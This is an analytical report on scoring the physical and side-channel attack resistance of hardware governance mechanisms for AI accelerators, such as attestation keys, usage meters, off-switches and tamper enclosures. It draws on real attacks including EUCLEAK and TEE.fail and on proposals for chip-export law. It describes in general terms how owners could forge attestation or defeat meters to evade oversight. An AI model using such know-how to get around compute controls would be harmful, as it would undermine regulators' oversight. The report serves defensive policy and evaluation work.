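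Evaluators had the advantage of access to the source code, while Roche had to work out the algorithm from measurements. However, he could keep returning to the problem, and a laboratory has limited time for each chip. The 80 evaluations were also far from independent, because they covered related chips with the same library code and laboratories can reuse earlier findings. According to BSI's 2008 report on the SLE 66 chips, for example, the evaluation reused specific results from the previous year's.

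A certified score therefore reflects the easiest attack the laboratory found. An easier attack may exist, and in this case one existed for 14 years.

The flaw does not affect every product with an Infineon chip, because some manufacturers write their own cryptographic software. heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* reported that German identity cards were not vulnerable, even though some contain the affected chips. Roche advised people to keep using their YubiKeys, since the devices still protect against phishing and his attack requires physical access.

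Signature counting, one of the fallback defences, would not work for governance mechanisms. Login devices count their signatures, so a website can detect a clone when its count is inconsistent with the original's. But an accelerator's owner would control both the original and the clone, and could keep their counts consistent.

### Cheap attacks on server memory

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of server processors. These areas are supposed to keep data secret even from someone who controls the rest of the machine's software. Intel's versions are called SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. All three attacks used an interposer, here meaning a probe board between the processor and its memory.

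According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the first two attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, affected Intel's third-generation Xeon processors with the older DDR4 memory. The WireTap team then extended its work to the newer DDR5 memory and called the result TEE.fail.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that the processors encrypt their memory deterministically. The same data at the same address always encrypts to the same value, so an observer can build a dictionary linking encrypted values to their contents. Intel used stronger encryption in earlier processors for personal computers, but gave it up so it could protect a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

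The team had six members, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company. They built their equipment for less than $1,000 with tweezers, simple soldering irons and an outdated logic analyser, an instrument that records digital signals. They attacked a fully updated Intel machine and extracted the key that authenticates its processor's attestation reports. They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors.

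The following estimate assumes that devising the attack took between one and four months, and that a proficient attacker could repeat it in a day:

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | More than one month: 5 | Less than one day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Access to samples | Fewer than 10: 0 | Fewer than 10: 0 |
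| Equipment | Standard: 1 | Standard: 2 |
| Total | 11 | 7 |

The sum is 18, which is enough only for AVA_VAN.2. ENISA's examples of specialised equipment include protocol analysers and oscilloscopes, so an evaluator might put the logic analyser in that category despite its second-hand price. The total would then be 22, which is enough for AVA_VAN.3.

Even 18 may be too high. ENISA's rule for shared keys does not strictly apply, because each processor has its own key, but an attacker with one genuine key can sign false reports for any number of other machines without repeating the attack. Without the exploitation points, the total is 11. The rule clearly applies to another of the team's targets, a blockchain network called Secret, whose machines all share a single master key, which the team obtained by attacking one machine.

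The attack on server memory is consistent with what the processor manufacturers claim. Intel states that physical attacks of this kind are outside the scope of its protections, and The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD plans no countermeasures for the same reason. A Common Criteria evaluation with the same exclusion would not count the attack, so a processor that an 18-point attack can break could still get a certificate. Infineon, by contrast, had claimed that its chips resist physical attack, and laboratories had tested the claim. An attack on those chips took a specialist many months, whereas the attack on server memory took less than $1,000 of equipment.

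Many customers seem to have overlooked the exclusion. Chuang and colleagues found blockchain services that rely on these processors so that users don't have to trust the machines' operator, although the manufacturers assume that the operator keeps attackers away from the hardware. A regulator who relied on such processors to supervise their owner would make the same mistake.

### What TEE.fail meant for Nvidia's attestation

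Nvidia's GPUs can produce signed reports showing that they are running in a protected mode called Confidential Computing. Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's attestation while running unprotected GPU workloads, and they did it without extracting a key from a GPU. They used their Intel key to forge reports about the host computer, then presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own. They demonstrated this with a programming notebook application and a language model chat application.

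The GPU's report was genuine, but it did not prove that the GPU was in the computer doing the work. The customer relied on the host processor's report for that. Accelerators with a governance mechanism could have the same weakness. An owner could keep one compliant accelerator to produce reports for a regulator while other machines do the restricted work. A high score for the accelerator's key would not prevent this, so the evaluation also has to cover the link between the report and the machine.

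Intel told the researchers that it cannot correct the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. According to Chuang and colleagues, some services now check that a processor is in a secure data centre, or accept only listed processors in places known to be secure. These checks rely on the data-centre operator being trustworthy, so they do little when the operator is the suspected attacker.

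### Why scores fall with age

The cost of attacking server memory shows how quickly an equipment rating can become outdated. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, had also spied on the connection between processor and memory, but they tracked which addresses a program used instead of decoding encrypted data. Chuang and colleagues report that the earlier work put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000, and call such figures vastly overestimated. Equipment at that price counts as specialised, while equipment at less than $1,000 counts as standard, which removes four points. The difference in cost comes partly from cheap second-hand instruments and partly from the discovery that cheap instruments were good enough, and both lower the score.

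Published methods reduce the points for time and expertise. Tarnovsky told Wilson that his attack took so long mainly because he had to learn how to do it, and that it was "not incredibly hard" once he knew. Such development effort no longer adds points after the certification bodies' cut-off date. If a later team could devise the SLE 66 attack in less than a month with fewer than ten chips, time would fall from 6 points to 3 and samples from 2 to 0, reducing the total from 31 to 26. The unchanged chip would then pass only AVA_VAN.4.

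The expertise rating falls more slowly for this kind of attack, because a FIB operator still counts as an expert. Side-channel attacks don't need a FIB operator, so their rating can fall further. Roche published his method in a report of almost 90 pages, and *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security company NCC Group received a request to reproduce it within months. If an expert can now do that in less than a month, EUCLEAK's score falls from 23 to 20. If the remaining work is simple enough for a proficient attacker, it falls to 17.

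A chip's score can also fall suddenly, as it did for Infineon's chips when Roche found a new way to attack them. Designers can respond to both kinds of decline in their next product, but chips already in use keep their old circuits and often their old software.

### How certificates expire and who reviews them

Certificates for the SLE 66 family contained a warning about this. In a 2008 certificate, BSI wrote that it was confirming the chip's resistance as of the certification date and that attack methods might evolve, and it recommended regular re-assessment. But a re-assessment took place only if the developer applied for one. The sec-certs database of security certificates lists an earlier certificate for the same family, from January 2007, as valid until September 2019, more than nine years after Tarnovsky's talk.

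Newer certificates expire sooner. BSI (2023) certified an Infineon smartcard controller for about five years, until 19 October 2028. The EUCC regulation also limits certificates to five years unless the national authority approves a longer period. If a vulnerability is found, the certificate holder must analyse its impact and, where applicable, calculate the attack potential. The score from the points table can therefore determine whether a newly published attack endangers an existing certificate.

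Developers often have the same chip certified again. BSI's *Certification Report EUCC-3087-2026-0013* (2026) also has the national number BSI-DSZ-CC-1156-V5-2026, where "V5" marks the product's fifth certificate. Repeat evaluations let laboratories apply attacks that have appeared since the previous evaluation, but they are less reliable at finding flaws that nobody has noticed. Roche lists five certificates between 2014 and 2022 for the chip version in the YubiKey 5, and none of the evaluations behind them found the flaw.

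Roche reported the flaw to Infineon and the German and French certification bodies in April 2024, and Infineon had a working correction by late July. But he noted that in the vast majority of cases nobody can update the cryptographic library on chips already in use, so those chips would stay vulnerable until their owners replaced them. YubiKey owners cannot update their devices either.

A regulator would face the same difficulty with accelerators. It could warn future buyers by withdrawing a certificate, but that would not change the chips already in data centres, and their owners may welcome the flaw.

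### What AI agents could change

AI agents could speed up this decline. O'Donoghue's May 2026 slides for GlobalPlatform list agentic AI under the time needed to find a vulnerability, but give no figures for its effect. On the same list, O'Donoghue asks whether evaluators could count reverse engineering as time instead of giving separate points for knowledge of the product. If agents make reverse engineering faster, an attacker can reconstruct more of the design without stealing it, so secrecy is worth less under either approach.

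The slides are about software attacks. For physical attacks, the likely effect depends on how much of the work is done on a computer. In EUCLEAK, most of it was. Roche recorded his first 1,000 signatures in about seven hours, then spent far longer working out which algorithm could have produced the patterns. He simulated possible explanations and compared the results with his recordings. An agent could test many explanations in parallel.

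TEE.fail also involved a lot of software work. The team had to work out how the processor distributes data across its memory modules and modify the operating system so that the right data passed through their interposer. An AI agent could help with both tasks, but a person would still have to solder the board.

Tarnovsky's attack would change least. Software could do much of the work of aligning microscope images and tracing the mesh, but it would not replace the FIB or its operator, and a slip of the needle would still destroy a chip.

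If an agent cut the identification time for EUCLEAK from more than four months to less than one, and let a proficient attacker do an expert's work, the score would fall from 23 to 17. The same reduction in time would lower Tarnovsky's score from 31 to 28, with the expertise points unchanged. These figures are hypothetical, but they suggest that ratings for side-channel attacks will become outdated sooner than those for invasive ones.

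The table has no clear place for this kind of help. ENISA's definition of equipment includes software and online services, so a subscription to an AI model would count. A subscription costing less than €10,000 would be standard equipment, which adds no points to an attack that already needs specialised tools. An agent could therefore remove six points from identification without adding any elsewhere. Evaluators would also have to decide whether a proficient attacker with a capable agent still counts as proficient. ENISA defines expertise by what the attacker can do, which would support rating the pair as an expert. But then the score would not reflect that many more people can now carry out the attack.

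### What certification bodies can say in reply

A certification body could answer that its certificates cover only the attacks that laboratories had considered by the date of issue. BSI's wording supports this, and it is a fair defence in Tarnovsky's case, since he spent months developing a method for that particular chip and the estimated score was high anyway. The defence is weaker for EUCLEAK, because the flaw was in the chips when each certificate was issued and side-channel analysis was already a standard part of the tests. Roche became suspicious when he saw that a sensitive calculation took a varying amount of time, a well-known warning sign.

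Certification bodies can also point out that few certified chips have publicly failed. Smartcards hold hundreds of certificates, but Roche names only a handful of important attacks by independent researchers. One was his team's earlier attack on an NXP chip in Google's Titan login key, which took about ten hours with the device and six hours of computation. He still considers security chips the best option for products that an attacker can get hold of, and the contrast with server processors supports his view.

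The public record understates how many chips attackers can break. Criminals and governments have good reasons to keep successful attacks secret. Independent researchers avoid some targets, and Roche writes that it is complicated for a small company like his to attack passports or other critical government products, even as a demonstration. Researchers also run out of time. Roche abandoned the EUCLEAK project in the summer of 2023 after his first version of the attack failed, and resumed it early the next year. If he had not, the 80 evaluations would still appear to have missed nothing.

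## Setting a required score for an AI accelerator

The highest smartcard level, AVA_VAN.5, starts at 31 points. That threshold may not suit an AI accelerator, whose owner could gain far more from an attack than a card thief but might have to break thousands of chips. To set its own requirement, a regulator has to know what the governance mechanism protects, who the attacker is, what they gain from one broken chip, how many chips they need to break, and whether they have to hide the attack.

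### What an attacker gets from one chip

An attacker can copy a stolen attestation key to other machines, but a falsified meter only frees the chip it is in. The number of chips an attacker must break depends on this difference:

| What the attacker defeats | What one broken chip yields | Chips the attacker must break |
|---|---|---|
| A key that all chips share | False statements from every chip | One |
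| A chip's own key, if nobody checks for duplicates | False statements for any number of machines | One |
| A chip's own key, listed in a register | False statements for that chip | Every chip the owner wants to misuse |
| A meter or licence check | Unlimited use of that chip | As many as the planned work needs |
| The protection of model weights | A copy of the model | One |

TEE.fail exposed the weakness in the second row. A register can remove this weakness if the regulator links each key to one chip and accepts no more work from that key than one chip could do.

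*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) draws a similar distinction. It proposes a system called FlexHEG, in which a small processor checks how an accelerator is used and an enclosure protects both from tampering. According to the paper, an attacker might need to compromise one device to steal data from such a system, but thousands or millions to get around a licensing scheme.

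Other sources indicate how many chips matter. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner) cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

### Whether the attacker has to hide

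O'Gara and colleagues adopt three settings from CNAS. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to being discovered. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend a lot but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very large sums and do not mind being discovered.

Petrie and Aarne describe who the attackers might be in three scenarios:

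- **Domestic oversight.** An AI company wants to break a rule without getting caught. Any participant could become a whistleblower, so it would probably involve only a few trusted employees. They might tamper with some chips and report them lost before an inspection, or buy details of a firmware flaw that would let them deny any intent.
- **Treaty verification.** A government cheats in secret. It could assign hundreds of specialists, and it might have helped design the hardware and left a weakness in it, such as an enclosure that a particular kind of laser can defeat.
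- **Treaty enforcement.** A government may openly abandon its commitments, put thousands of experts to work on the chips and set up a routine process for disabling the mechanism across its whole fleet.

Domestic oversight falls between the minimally and covertly adversarial settings, depending on how much the company would spend. Treaty verification is covertly adversarial, and treaty enforcement can suddenly become openly adversarial.

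Tamper evidence deters only attackers who have to hide their tampering. CNAS thinks it could be enough where occasional inspections are possible. Petrie and Aarne agree when the goal is treaty verification, but for enforcement they want an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator before the attacker can get control of it.

Inspections work better when the attacker has to tamper with more chips. Suppose an owner has 10,000 accelerators, and inspectors pick 60 at random and recognise any sign of tampering. If the owner has tampered with 500 chips, the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. With ten chips the chance is about 6%, and with one chip it is 0.6%. Inspections therefore protect a meter, which an owner has to defeat on many chips, far better than a shared key, which the owner can extract from a single chip.

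The required score for an exported chip should reflect where the chip might end up as well as where the exporter sends it. A customer in an allied country may have strong reasons to avoid being caught tampering with its chips. If it resells them to a buyer in a country that admits no inspectors, the new owner has little reason to hide tampering.

### Comparing the cost of an attack with the gain

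Petrie and Aarne don't ask for perfect security. They want circumvention to cost more than it is worth for most actors in most circumstances. In a simple model, deterrence requires

F + N·m > G

where F is the cost of devising the attack, m is the cost of repeating it on each chip, N is the number of chips and G is the attacker's total gain. If the attacker also risks a penalty, the regulator can add the expected penalty to the left-hand side.

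Tarnovsky's attack on the Infineon chip gives rough values: about $200,000 for F and, with seven hours of microscope time per chip at $350 an hour, $2,450 for m. If the attacker needs the microscope for all of that time, the costs are:

| Chips | Total cost if each chip has its own key | Cost per chip | Total cost if all chips share a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $202,450 | $202,450 | $200,000 |
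| 100 | $445,000 | $4,450 | $200,000 |
| 10,000 | $24.7 million | $2,470 | $200,000 |
| 450,000 | $1.1 billion | $2,450 | $200,000 |

The same kind of attack on a modern accelerator would probably cost much more, because the circuits are far finer. But as the number of chips grew, F would still matter less, and the cost per chip would approach m.

The gain often grows with the number of chips too. If each unlocked chip is worth an amount g to the attacker, the condition becomes F/N + m > g. With Tarnovsky's costs and a g of $10,000, the attack becomes worthwhile at 27 chips. Since the attack scores an estimated 31 points, even a chip in the highest band might not deter the owner of a large data centre.

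The rating's two phases, identification and exploitation, correspond roughly to the costs F and m, but the points don't convert into money. A €1 million machine adds six points to exploitation whether the attacker uses it on one chip or on 10,000, although in the second case it costs only €100 per chip.

The opposite problem arises when an attack destroys chips. Suppose the attack ruins one accelerator in five, and each is worth $30,000. Each success then takes 1.25 attempts and destroys $7,500 worth of chips on average, which raises m from $2,450 to about $10,560. The points for samples stay at zero, because the attacker still needs fewer than ten chips per success.

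A regulator should therefore ask the laboratory for an estimate of the working hours, machine time and destroyed chips per repetition, as well as the points. The regulator could then calculate m directly and compare it with what an unlocked chip is worth.

### One key extraction, scored twice

A hypothetical attack shows how much depends on whether chips share a key. The attacker separates the dies of an accelerator, reconnects them on a replacement board, edits the compute die with a focused ion beam (FIB) and reads out the attestation key with a probe:

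| Factor | Identification | Exploitation, if each chip has its own key |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | More than one month: 5 | Less than one week: 4 |
| Expertise | Multiple expert: 7 | Expert: 4 |
| Knowledge of the target | Sensitive: 4 | Public: 0 |
| Access to samples | Fewer than 30: 1 | Fewer than 10: 0 |
| Package preparation | High: 2 | High: 4 |
| Equipment | Multiple bespoke: 7 | Bespoke: 6 |
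| Total | 26 | 18 |

With the same circuit, package and attacker's tools, the total depends on whether chips share a key. If each chip has its own key, the total is 44 and the chip passes AVA_VAN.5. If all chips share the key, exploitation adds no points, so the total stays at 26 and the chip passes only AVA_VAN.4.

The chip with its own key also has more room for error. Each cell gives the total and the highest AVA_VAN level passed:

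| Change | Shared key | Own key |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 (level 4) | 44 (level 5) |
| The attacker finds an easy way through the package | 24 (level 3) | 38 (level 5) |
| The design becomes public | 22 (level 3) | 40 (level 5) |
| Both | 20 (level 2) | 34 (level 5) |

Giving each chip its own key therefore raises the score more than any package could, and probably costs less. But designers have to look for less obvious shared secrets. For example, if every chip calculates its key from its serial number and the same master secret, an attacker who extracts the master secret from one chip can calculate every other chip's key.

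In one of Petrie and Aarne's designs, the enclosure's electrical properties generate a key that decrypts the accelerator's firmware, so cutting into the enclosure destroys the key and stops the chip from starting. But if all accelerators use the same firmware, one decrypted copy works on all of them, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it. It would be better to encrypt data that differ from chip to chip, such as individual calibration values.

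### Proposed requirements for four mechanisms

The minimum scores in this table are proposals, not values from CNAS, Petrie or an existing standard. They treat the design as public, because nobody can reverse a leak. The first three use the smartcard table, and the last two use the table for devices in security boxes:

| Mechanism | Proposed minimum score | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation key | 36 | A separate key for each chip and a register that detects duplicates |
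| Usage meter or licence check | 31, or 25 for attacks that leave visible traces | Random inspections; without them, 31 for every attack |
| Distributed off-switch | 31 for the easiest way to unlock the whole chip | Several independent designs and an estimate of the cost per chip |
| Tamper-evident FlexHEG enclosure | 25, without points for samples | Random inspections |
| Tamper-responsive FlexHEG enclosure | 35, without points for samples | A response that works even when the accelerator is unplugged |

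The scores assume an attacker who is willing to spend a lot. In a minimally adversarial setting, a regulator could accept one AVA_VAN level lower for physical attacks. The regulator should be stricter about software, because a company that avoids visible tampering may still use a firmware flaw it can deny knowing about.

#### The attestation key

An attestation key needs the highest score because an attacker may profit from extracting just one, and random inspections would probably miss a single opened chip. The margin above 31 allows for ageing. A chip that starts at 36 could lose five points, as in the estimate for Tarnovsky's attack, and stay in the highest band.

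The hypothetical key extraction would score 40 points if the design were public, which would meet this requirement. A certificate shows only the level, so the regulator would need to see the laboratory's points for each factor. After TEE.fail, the regulator should also require the security target to cover the link between the report and the machine doing the work.

#### The usage meter or licence check

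Someone who wants to train a large model without permission has to defeat the meter on thousands of chips, so the cost per chip matters most. Non-invasive attacks are the main danger because they are cheap to repeat. In their design goals, Petrie and Aarne require security against non-invasive attacks, so that nobody can get around the rules at scale, but only resistance to invasive ones.

Suppose an expert takes less than a month to find a voltage glitch that rolls back a licence counter, using a standard glitching station and public information. Identification scores 9 points: 3 for time, 5 for expertise and 1 for equipment. If a proficient technician can then repeat the glitch within an hour, exploitation adds 2 points for expertise and 2 for equipment. The total is 13, which is too low for any AVA_VAN level. At $100 for an hour's work on each chip, unlocking 10,000 accelerators would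 cost about $1 million.

An invasive attack on the same counter would leave marks on the package or the silicon. Because the owner would need to alter many chips, random inspections would have a good chance of finding one, which is why 25 points could be enough. But inspectors must be able to see the marks, and they may have to remove the accelerator's cooler to see some of them. They must also treat any chip the owner reports lost as possibly tampered with.

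Designers can make falsification harder by measuring several quantities. O'Gara and colleagues list clock cycles, energy, memory transfers and traffic between chips as options, and suggest that redundant measurements would reduce the risk from tampering. An owner who slowed down the cycle counter would then also have to make the energy reading match. This could make an attack considerably harder while adding few points to its rating, because layers of protection count for little in the table.

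#### Petrie's distributed off-switch

An ordinary licence check may depend on a single circuit, and an attacker who disables it unlocks the whole chip. Petrie proposes putting thousands of small security blocks in each accelerator instead. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as directing data packets left or right, so the chip makes errors if even a few blocks do not work.

When the chip starts up, every block has a usage allowance of zero. Each block generates a long random number and sends it, usually through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises use. The authoriser signs a licence for that number and returns it. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance, then subtracts one for each operation and stops working when the allowance reaches zero.

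In the main design, the blocks store only a public key, so an attacker has no secret to extract. The blocks also store no licence number that an attacker could roll back, because each licence is valid only for one random number. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, and Petrie calculates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100.

Physically disabling the blocks would be very laborious. Petrie expects an attacker to need thousands of precise circuit edits per chip, and notes that the smallest features of the latest chips are finer than most common FIB tools can resolve. A plausible rating would be:

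| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | More than four months: 6 | More than one month: 8 |
| Expertise | Multiple expert: 7 | Expert: 4 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Access to samples | Fewer than 100: 2 | Fewer than 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Multiple bespoke: 7 | Bespoke: 6 |
| Total | 22 | 18 |

The sum is 40 points. If unlocking a chip took 1,000 edits of one hour each, the microscope time would cost $350,000 at Tarnovsky's rate of $350 an hour, probably far more than a new accelerator.

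But an attacker may find a way to unlock all the blocks at once. Suppose an expert spends more than four months looking for a design flaw and finds a sequence of signals that increases the allowance in every block. Identification scores 6 points for time, 5 for expertise and 1 for a standard computer. If a layman can then run the attack as a program in a few minutes, exploitation adds 2 points for the computer. The total is 14, which is too low for any AVA_VAN level, even though the physical attack on the same chip scores 40.

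Petrie anticipates this problem and recommends putting several independently designed types of block on each chip, so that an attacker has to find a separate flaw in each type. He also recommends mathematical proofs that the simple circuits behave as intended. The evaluation should test each type of block separately, then rate the complete attack on all of them.

Petrie also argues that an attacker using voltage or laser glitches would have to defeat thousands of separate circuits. This is a strong argument if all the glitches have to work at the same moment. If each glitch independently had a 99% chance of working, an attacker would defeat all the circuits on a chip with 1,000 of them only about once in 23,000 attempts.

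The argument is much weaker if successes add up. Suppose a glitch affects the whole chip and works on each block half the time, and each success gives that block an allowance that lasts for hours. After 15 glitches, the attacker has about a 97% chance of having unlocked all 1,000 blocks. Petrie suggests detectors that would reset a block's allowance when they sense a glitch. The laboratory should test those detectors as carefully as the signature check.

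Some of Petrie's alternative designs do store secrets in the blocks, in case public-key cryptography is broken in the future. He recommends a different secret for each block, so that reading one does not unlock the others. In every version that uses signed licences, the authoriser's private key would be an even better target, because whoever steals it can sign unlimited licences without touching a chip. Petrie would require several parties to cooperate before anyone can use that key, and would use different keys for different batches of chips, but a chip's score does not cover the security of these keys.

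#### The FlexHEG enclosure

FlexHEG's guarantee processor needs reliable information about what the accelerator is doing. In the design that Petrie and Aarne favour for stronger guarantees, all data entering and leaving the accelerator pass through a component that the processor can read. They suggest putting this component in place of the network controller, an approach that could work with existing accelerators. The enclosure has to surround both the component and the accelerator, because an owner who intercepted the connection between them could feed the component false data.

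The table for devices in security boxes fits this enclosure better, but the proposed scores leave out that table's points for samples because an accelerator's owner already has plenty of samples.

For a tamper-evident enclosure, the evaluator should count only attacks that inspectors wouldn't notice, and should include the work of repairing the damage in the score. Suppose an attack takes more than a month to devise, with multiple experts and bespoke tools, and less than a week to repeat, with one expert and bespoke tools. It scores 27 points, which would meet the proposed minimum of 25.

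The 35 points for a tamper-responsive enclosure would be much harder to reach. If the design is public and samples earn no points, even an attack that takes more than a month to devise and up to a month to repeat, with multiple experts and multiple bespoke tools in both phases, scores exactly 35. Designers may not achieve this for an accelerator, in which case a regulator in an openly adversarial setting should not rely on the enclosure alone.

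Heat is one obstacle. Petrie and Aarne note that an Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which air or liquid has to carry out of the enclosure. They suggest passing air through a metallised foam that blocks any straight path for a tool, and using radio sensors to detect changes in the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, a sealed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside.

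An owner can also disguise an attack as maintenance if technicians often open enclosures for repairs. Petrie and Aarne cite a 54-day training run by Meta on 16,000 H100s that had 466 interruptions. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware problems. Petrie and Aarne would prefer enclosures that stay closed permanently, with spare accelerators inside to replace any that fail.

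Larger enclosures are quicker to develop, because they can follow the standard dimensions of a server tray or rack. But they reduce the attacker's effort per chip. If opening an enclosure takes a week, a team working on one at a time would need 10,000 weeks to reach 10,000 accelerators in separate enclosures. If each enclosure held a rack of 72, the team would need 139 weeks.

The response also has to stop the accelerator from working. Petrie and Aarne consider using charged capacitors to destroy critical circuits with a voltage surge. Designers could add these capacitors to existing boards. Another option is to build many one-time switches into the chip and trigger them during an attack, but this requires a new chip design. A battery would keep the sensors running when the owner disconnects the power.

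Such a response would make false alarms expensive. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a low false-alarm rate per chip could disrupt a cluster of thousands. A manufacturer might therefore make the sensors less sensitive, so the laboratory should attack the enclosure with the sensors at the settings customers will receive.

### What existing documents and laws require

OpenPRoT is an open-source firmware project for the component that a computing platform relies on for its security. Its *Threat Model* already describes attackers in the terms of the smartcard table. It assumes attackers with physical and remote access, skills ranging from layman to expert, and equipment up to bespoke. It treats knowledge of the product as public because the code is open, but knowledge of signing keys as critical. The assets it lists for protection include private keys and anti-rollback counters, which many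 governance mechanisms would also need.

OpenPRoT sets no required score. Companies that use the firmware must list the threats to their product, the countermeasures and the test results, but the table they must fill in has no column for points. OpenPRoT's profile also leaves out two of the smartcard table's highest levels, multiple experts and multiple bespoke tools. An attack within the profile could still reach 31 points. For example, one expert with bespoke tools and public knowledge scores 20, and time adds 11 if the attack takes more than a month to devise and between a week and a month to repeat.

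O'Gara and colleagues start instead from FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic modules. They call for regular audits against "FIPS-inspired standards tailored to AI hardware", and suggest building on levels 3 and 4 with added requirements for side-channel protection and high-performance chips. A regulator could combine such a standard with a minimum attack-potential score, which the FIPS levels do not include.

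Neither OpenPRoT's profile nor Petrie's list of attacks and countermeasures gives a score for a particular chip. A buyer who wants a rating for an accelerator should look for a certificate whose security target covers sophisticated physical attacks. Nvidia excludes these attacks for the H100.

The U.S. Chip Security Act would require exporters to protect advanced chips against diversion. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the version that Senator Tom Cotton introduced would require location checks within 180 days, reports of any tampering, and stronger "secondary" protections later. But the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would also accept periodic audits, or certifications by an American company that keeps secure control of the chips. Location checks could use software or firmware alone.

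*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism that reliably shows whether someone has diverted a chip, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the law takes effect. The quoted requirement contains no AVA_VAN or FIPS level and does not specify how strong an attacker the mechanism must withstand.

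Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, also objects that the bill calls for periodic inspections instead of random ones. Owners who know when inspectors are coming can move evidence. Predictable inspections would also undermine the lower scores proposed for tamper-evident hardware, which depend on the owner not knowing which chips inspectors will examine or when.

The public dispute has been about whether tracking is possible at all. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). It is much easier to show that a chip can report its location than to show that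 its owner can't make it report a false one.

The bill's final wording was still open on 4 December 2026, when Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Senator Tim Scott had cleared three chip-export bills for the annual defence bill and that Congress could publish the full text within days. One of the three would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Any new owners in China would then have obtained the chips illegally, and American inspectors could not visit those owners.

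The Commerce Department could set a required level even if Congress does not. It already regulates AI chip exports through its own rules, including an interim final rule in November 2026 (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*). CNAS has proposed export licences that depend on a chip's security features and its destination. The department might then accept a tamper-evident chip at AVA_VAN.4 for an allied country that allows random inspections. For a country that does not allow inspections, it could require AVA_VAN.5, a separate key for each chip, and proof that repeating the cheapest known attack costs more than an unlocked chip is worth.

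## Where the scores fail against state laboratories

A country that refuses inspections can hand its accelerators to a state laboratory, meaning a chip-analysis laboratory that a government runs or funds and that has permanent staff and equipment. An evaluator can score an attack by such a laboratory with the smartcard table, but the total is a poor guide to whether the attack would succeed and on how many chips.

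### One band for everything from 31 points up

The five main factors can add up to 67 points, 32 for devising an attack and 35 for repeating it. The highest band starts at 31, so it covers more than half the scale. Tarnovsky's attack on the Infineon chip, the work of one specialist at an estimated commercial cost of $200,000, scores about 31. The hypothetical extraction of an accelerator's own key, with several experts and several bespoke tools, scores 44. Two chips whose easiest attacks scored 31 and 44 would both pass AVA_VAN.5.

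The attackers in this band differ even more than the scores do. Petrie designed his distributed off-switch mainly against a clandestine non-state project with $1 billion to spend, which is 5,000 times Tarnovsky's estimate. He treats a state that openly attacks its own chips as the more ambitious case.

RAND, an American research institute, ranks attackers instead of attacks, using five levels of operational capacity. OC1 covers amateurs, OC2 professional opportunists, OC3 criminal syndicates and insiders, OC4 the standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions, and OC5 the top-priority operations of the most capable ones. RAND made these levels for operations such as stealing model weights, so they don't convert exactly into points. But a well-funded criminal syndicate could hire a specialist like Tarnovsky, so an OC3 attacker may be able to break a chip that only just reaches AVA_VAN.5.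 A chip that could withstand an OC4 attacker would get the same certificate.

No other standard fills this gap yet. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that FIPS 140-3 was not explicitly designed for state attackers, and that specifications for tamper resistance against OC5 still have to be written. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which is meant to counter attacks by nation states, tells buyers to put tamper protection for accelerators in their contracts before the chip design is final. Its guidance on accelerators sets no attack-potential score. It also protects a chip's owner from outsiders, whereas a regulator may need protection from the owner.

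A certification body could reply that a certificate needs only a pass mark, and that no card issuer has to distinguish 35 points from 45. A regulator who does need that distinction can ask for the total. The total is of limited help, though, because many of the points above 31 stand for things that a state laboratory would not find hard to get.

### Experts and machines already paid for

Expertise and equipment account for 24 of the 44 points in the key extraction. A criminal group would have to find the specialists and rent or buy the machines, but a state laboratory already has both for other work. If a €1 million machine runs for 5,000 hours a year over eight years, it costs €25 an hour before wages and upkeep, compared with $350 an hour for Tarnovsky's microscope.

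The next table removes what such a laboratory may already have. ENISA's rules don't allow this as a rating, but it shows where the points come from:

| Points removed | Remaining total |
|---|---|
| None | 44 |
| Expertise (11) | 33 |
| Equipment (13) | 20 |
| Knowledge of the design (4) | 16 |
| Samples (1) | 15 |

The 15 points left are nine for time and six for opening the package. A total of 15 is too low for any band.

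The equipment categories also don't distinguish between prices above €200,000, so a €250,000 instrument and a €10 million one both count as bespoke. "Multiple bespoke" adds four points at most, and only if the attack needs different types of bespoke tool, so 40 identical focused ion beam (FIB) stations count the same as one. Similarly, "multiple expert" requires expertise in separate fields, so 40 specialists in circuit editing count as one expert.

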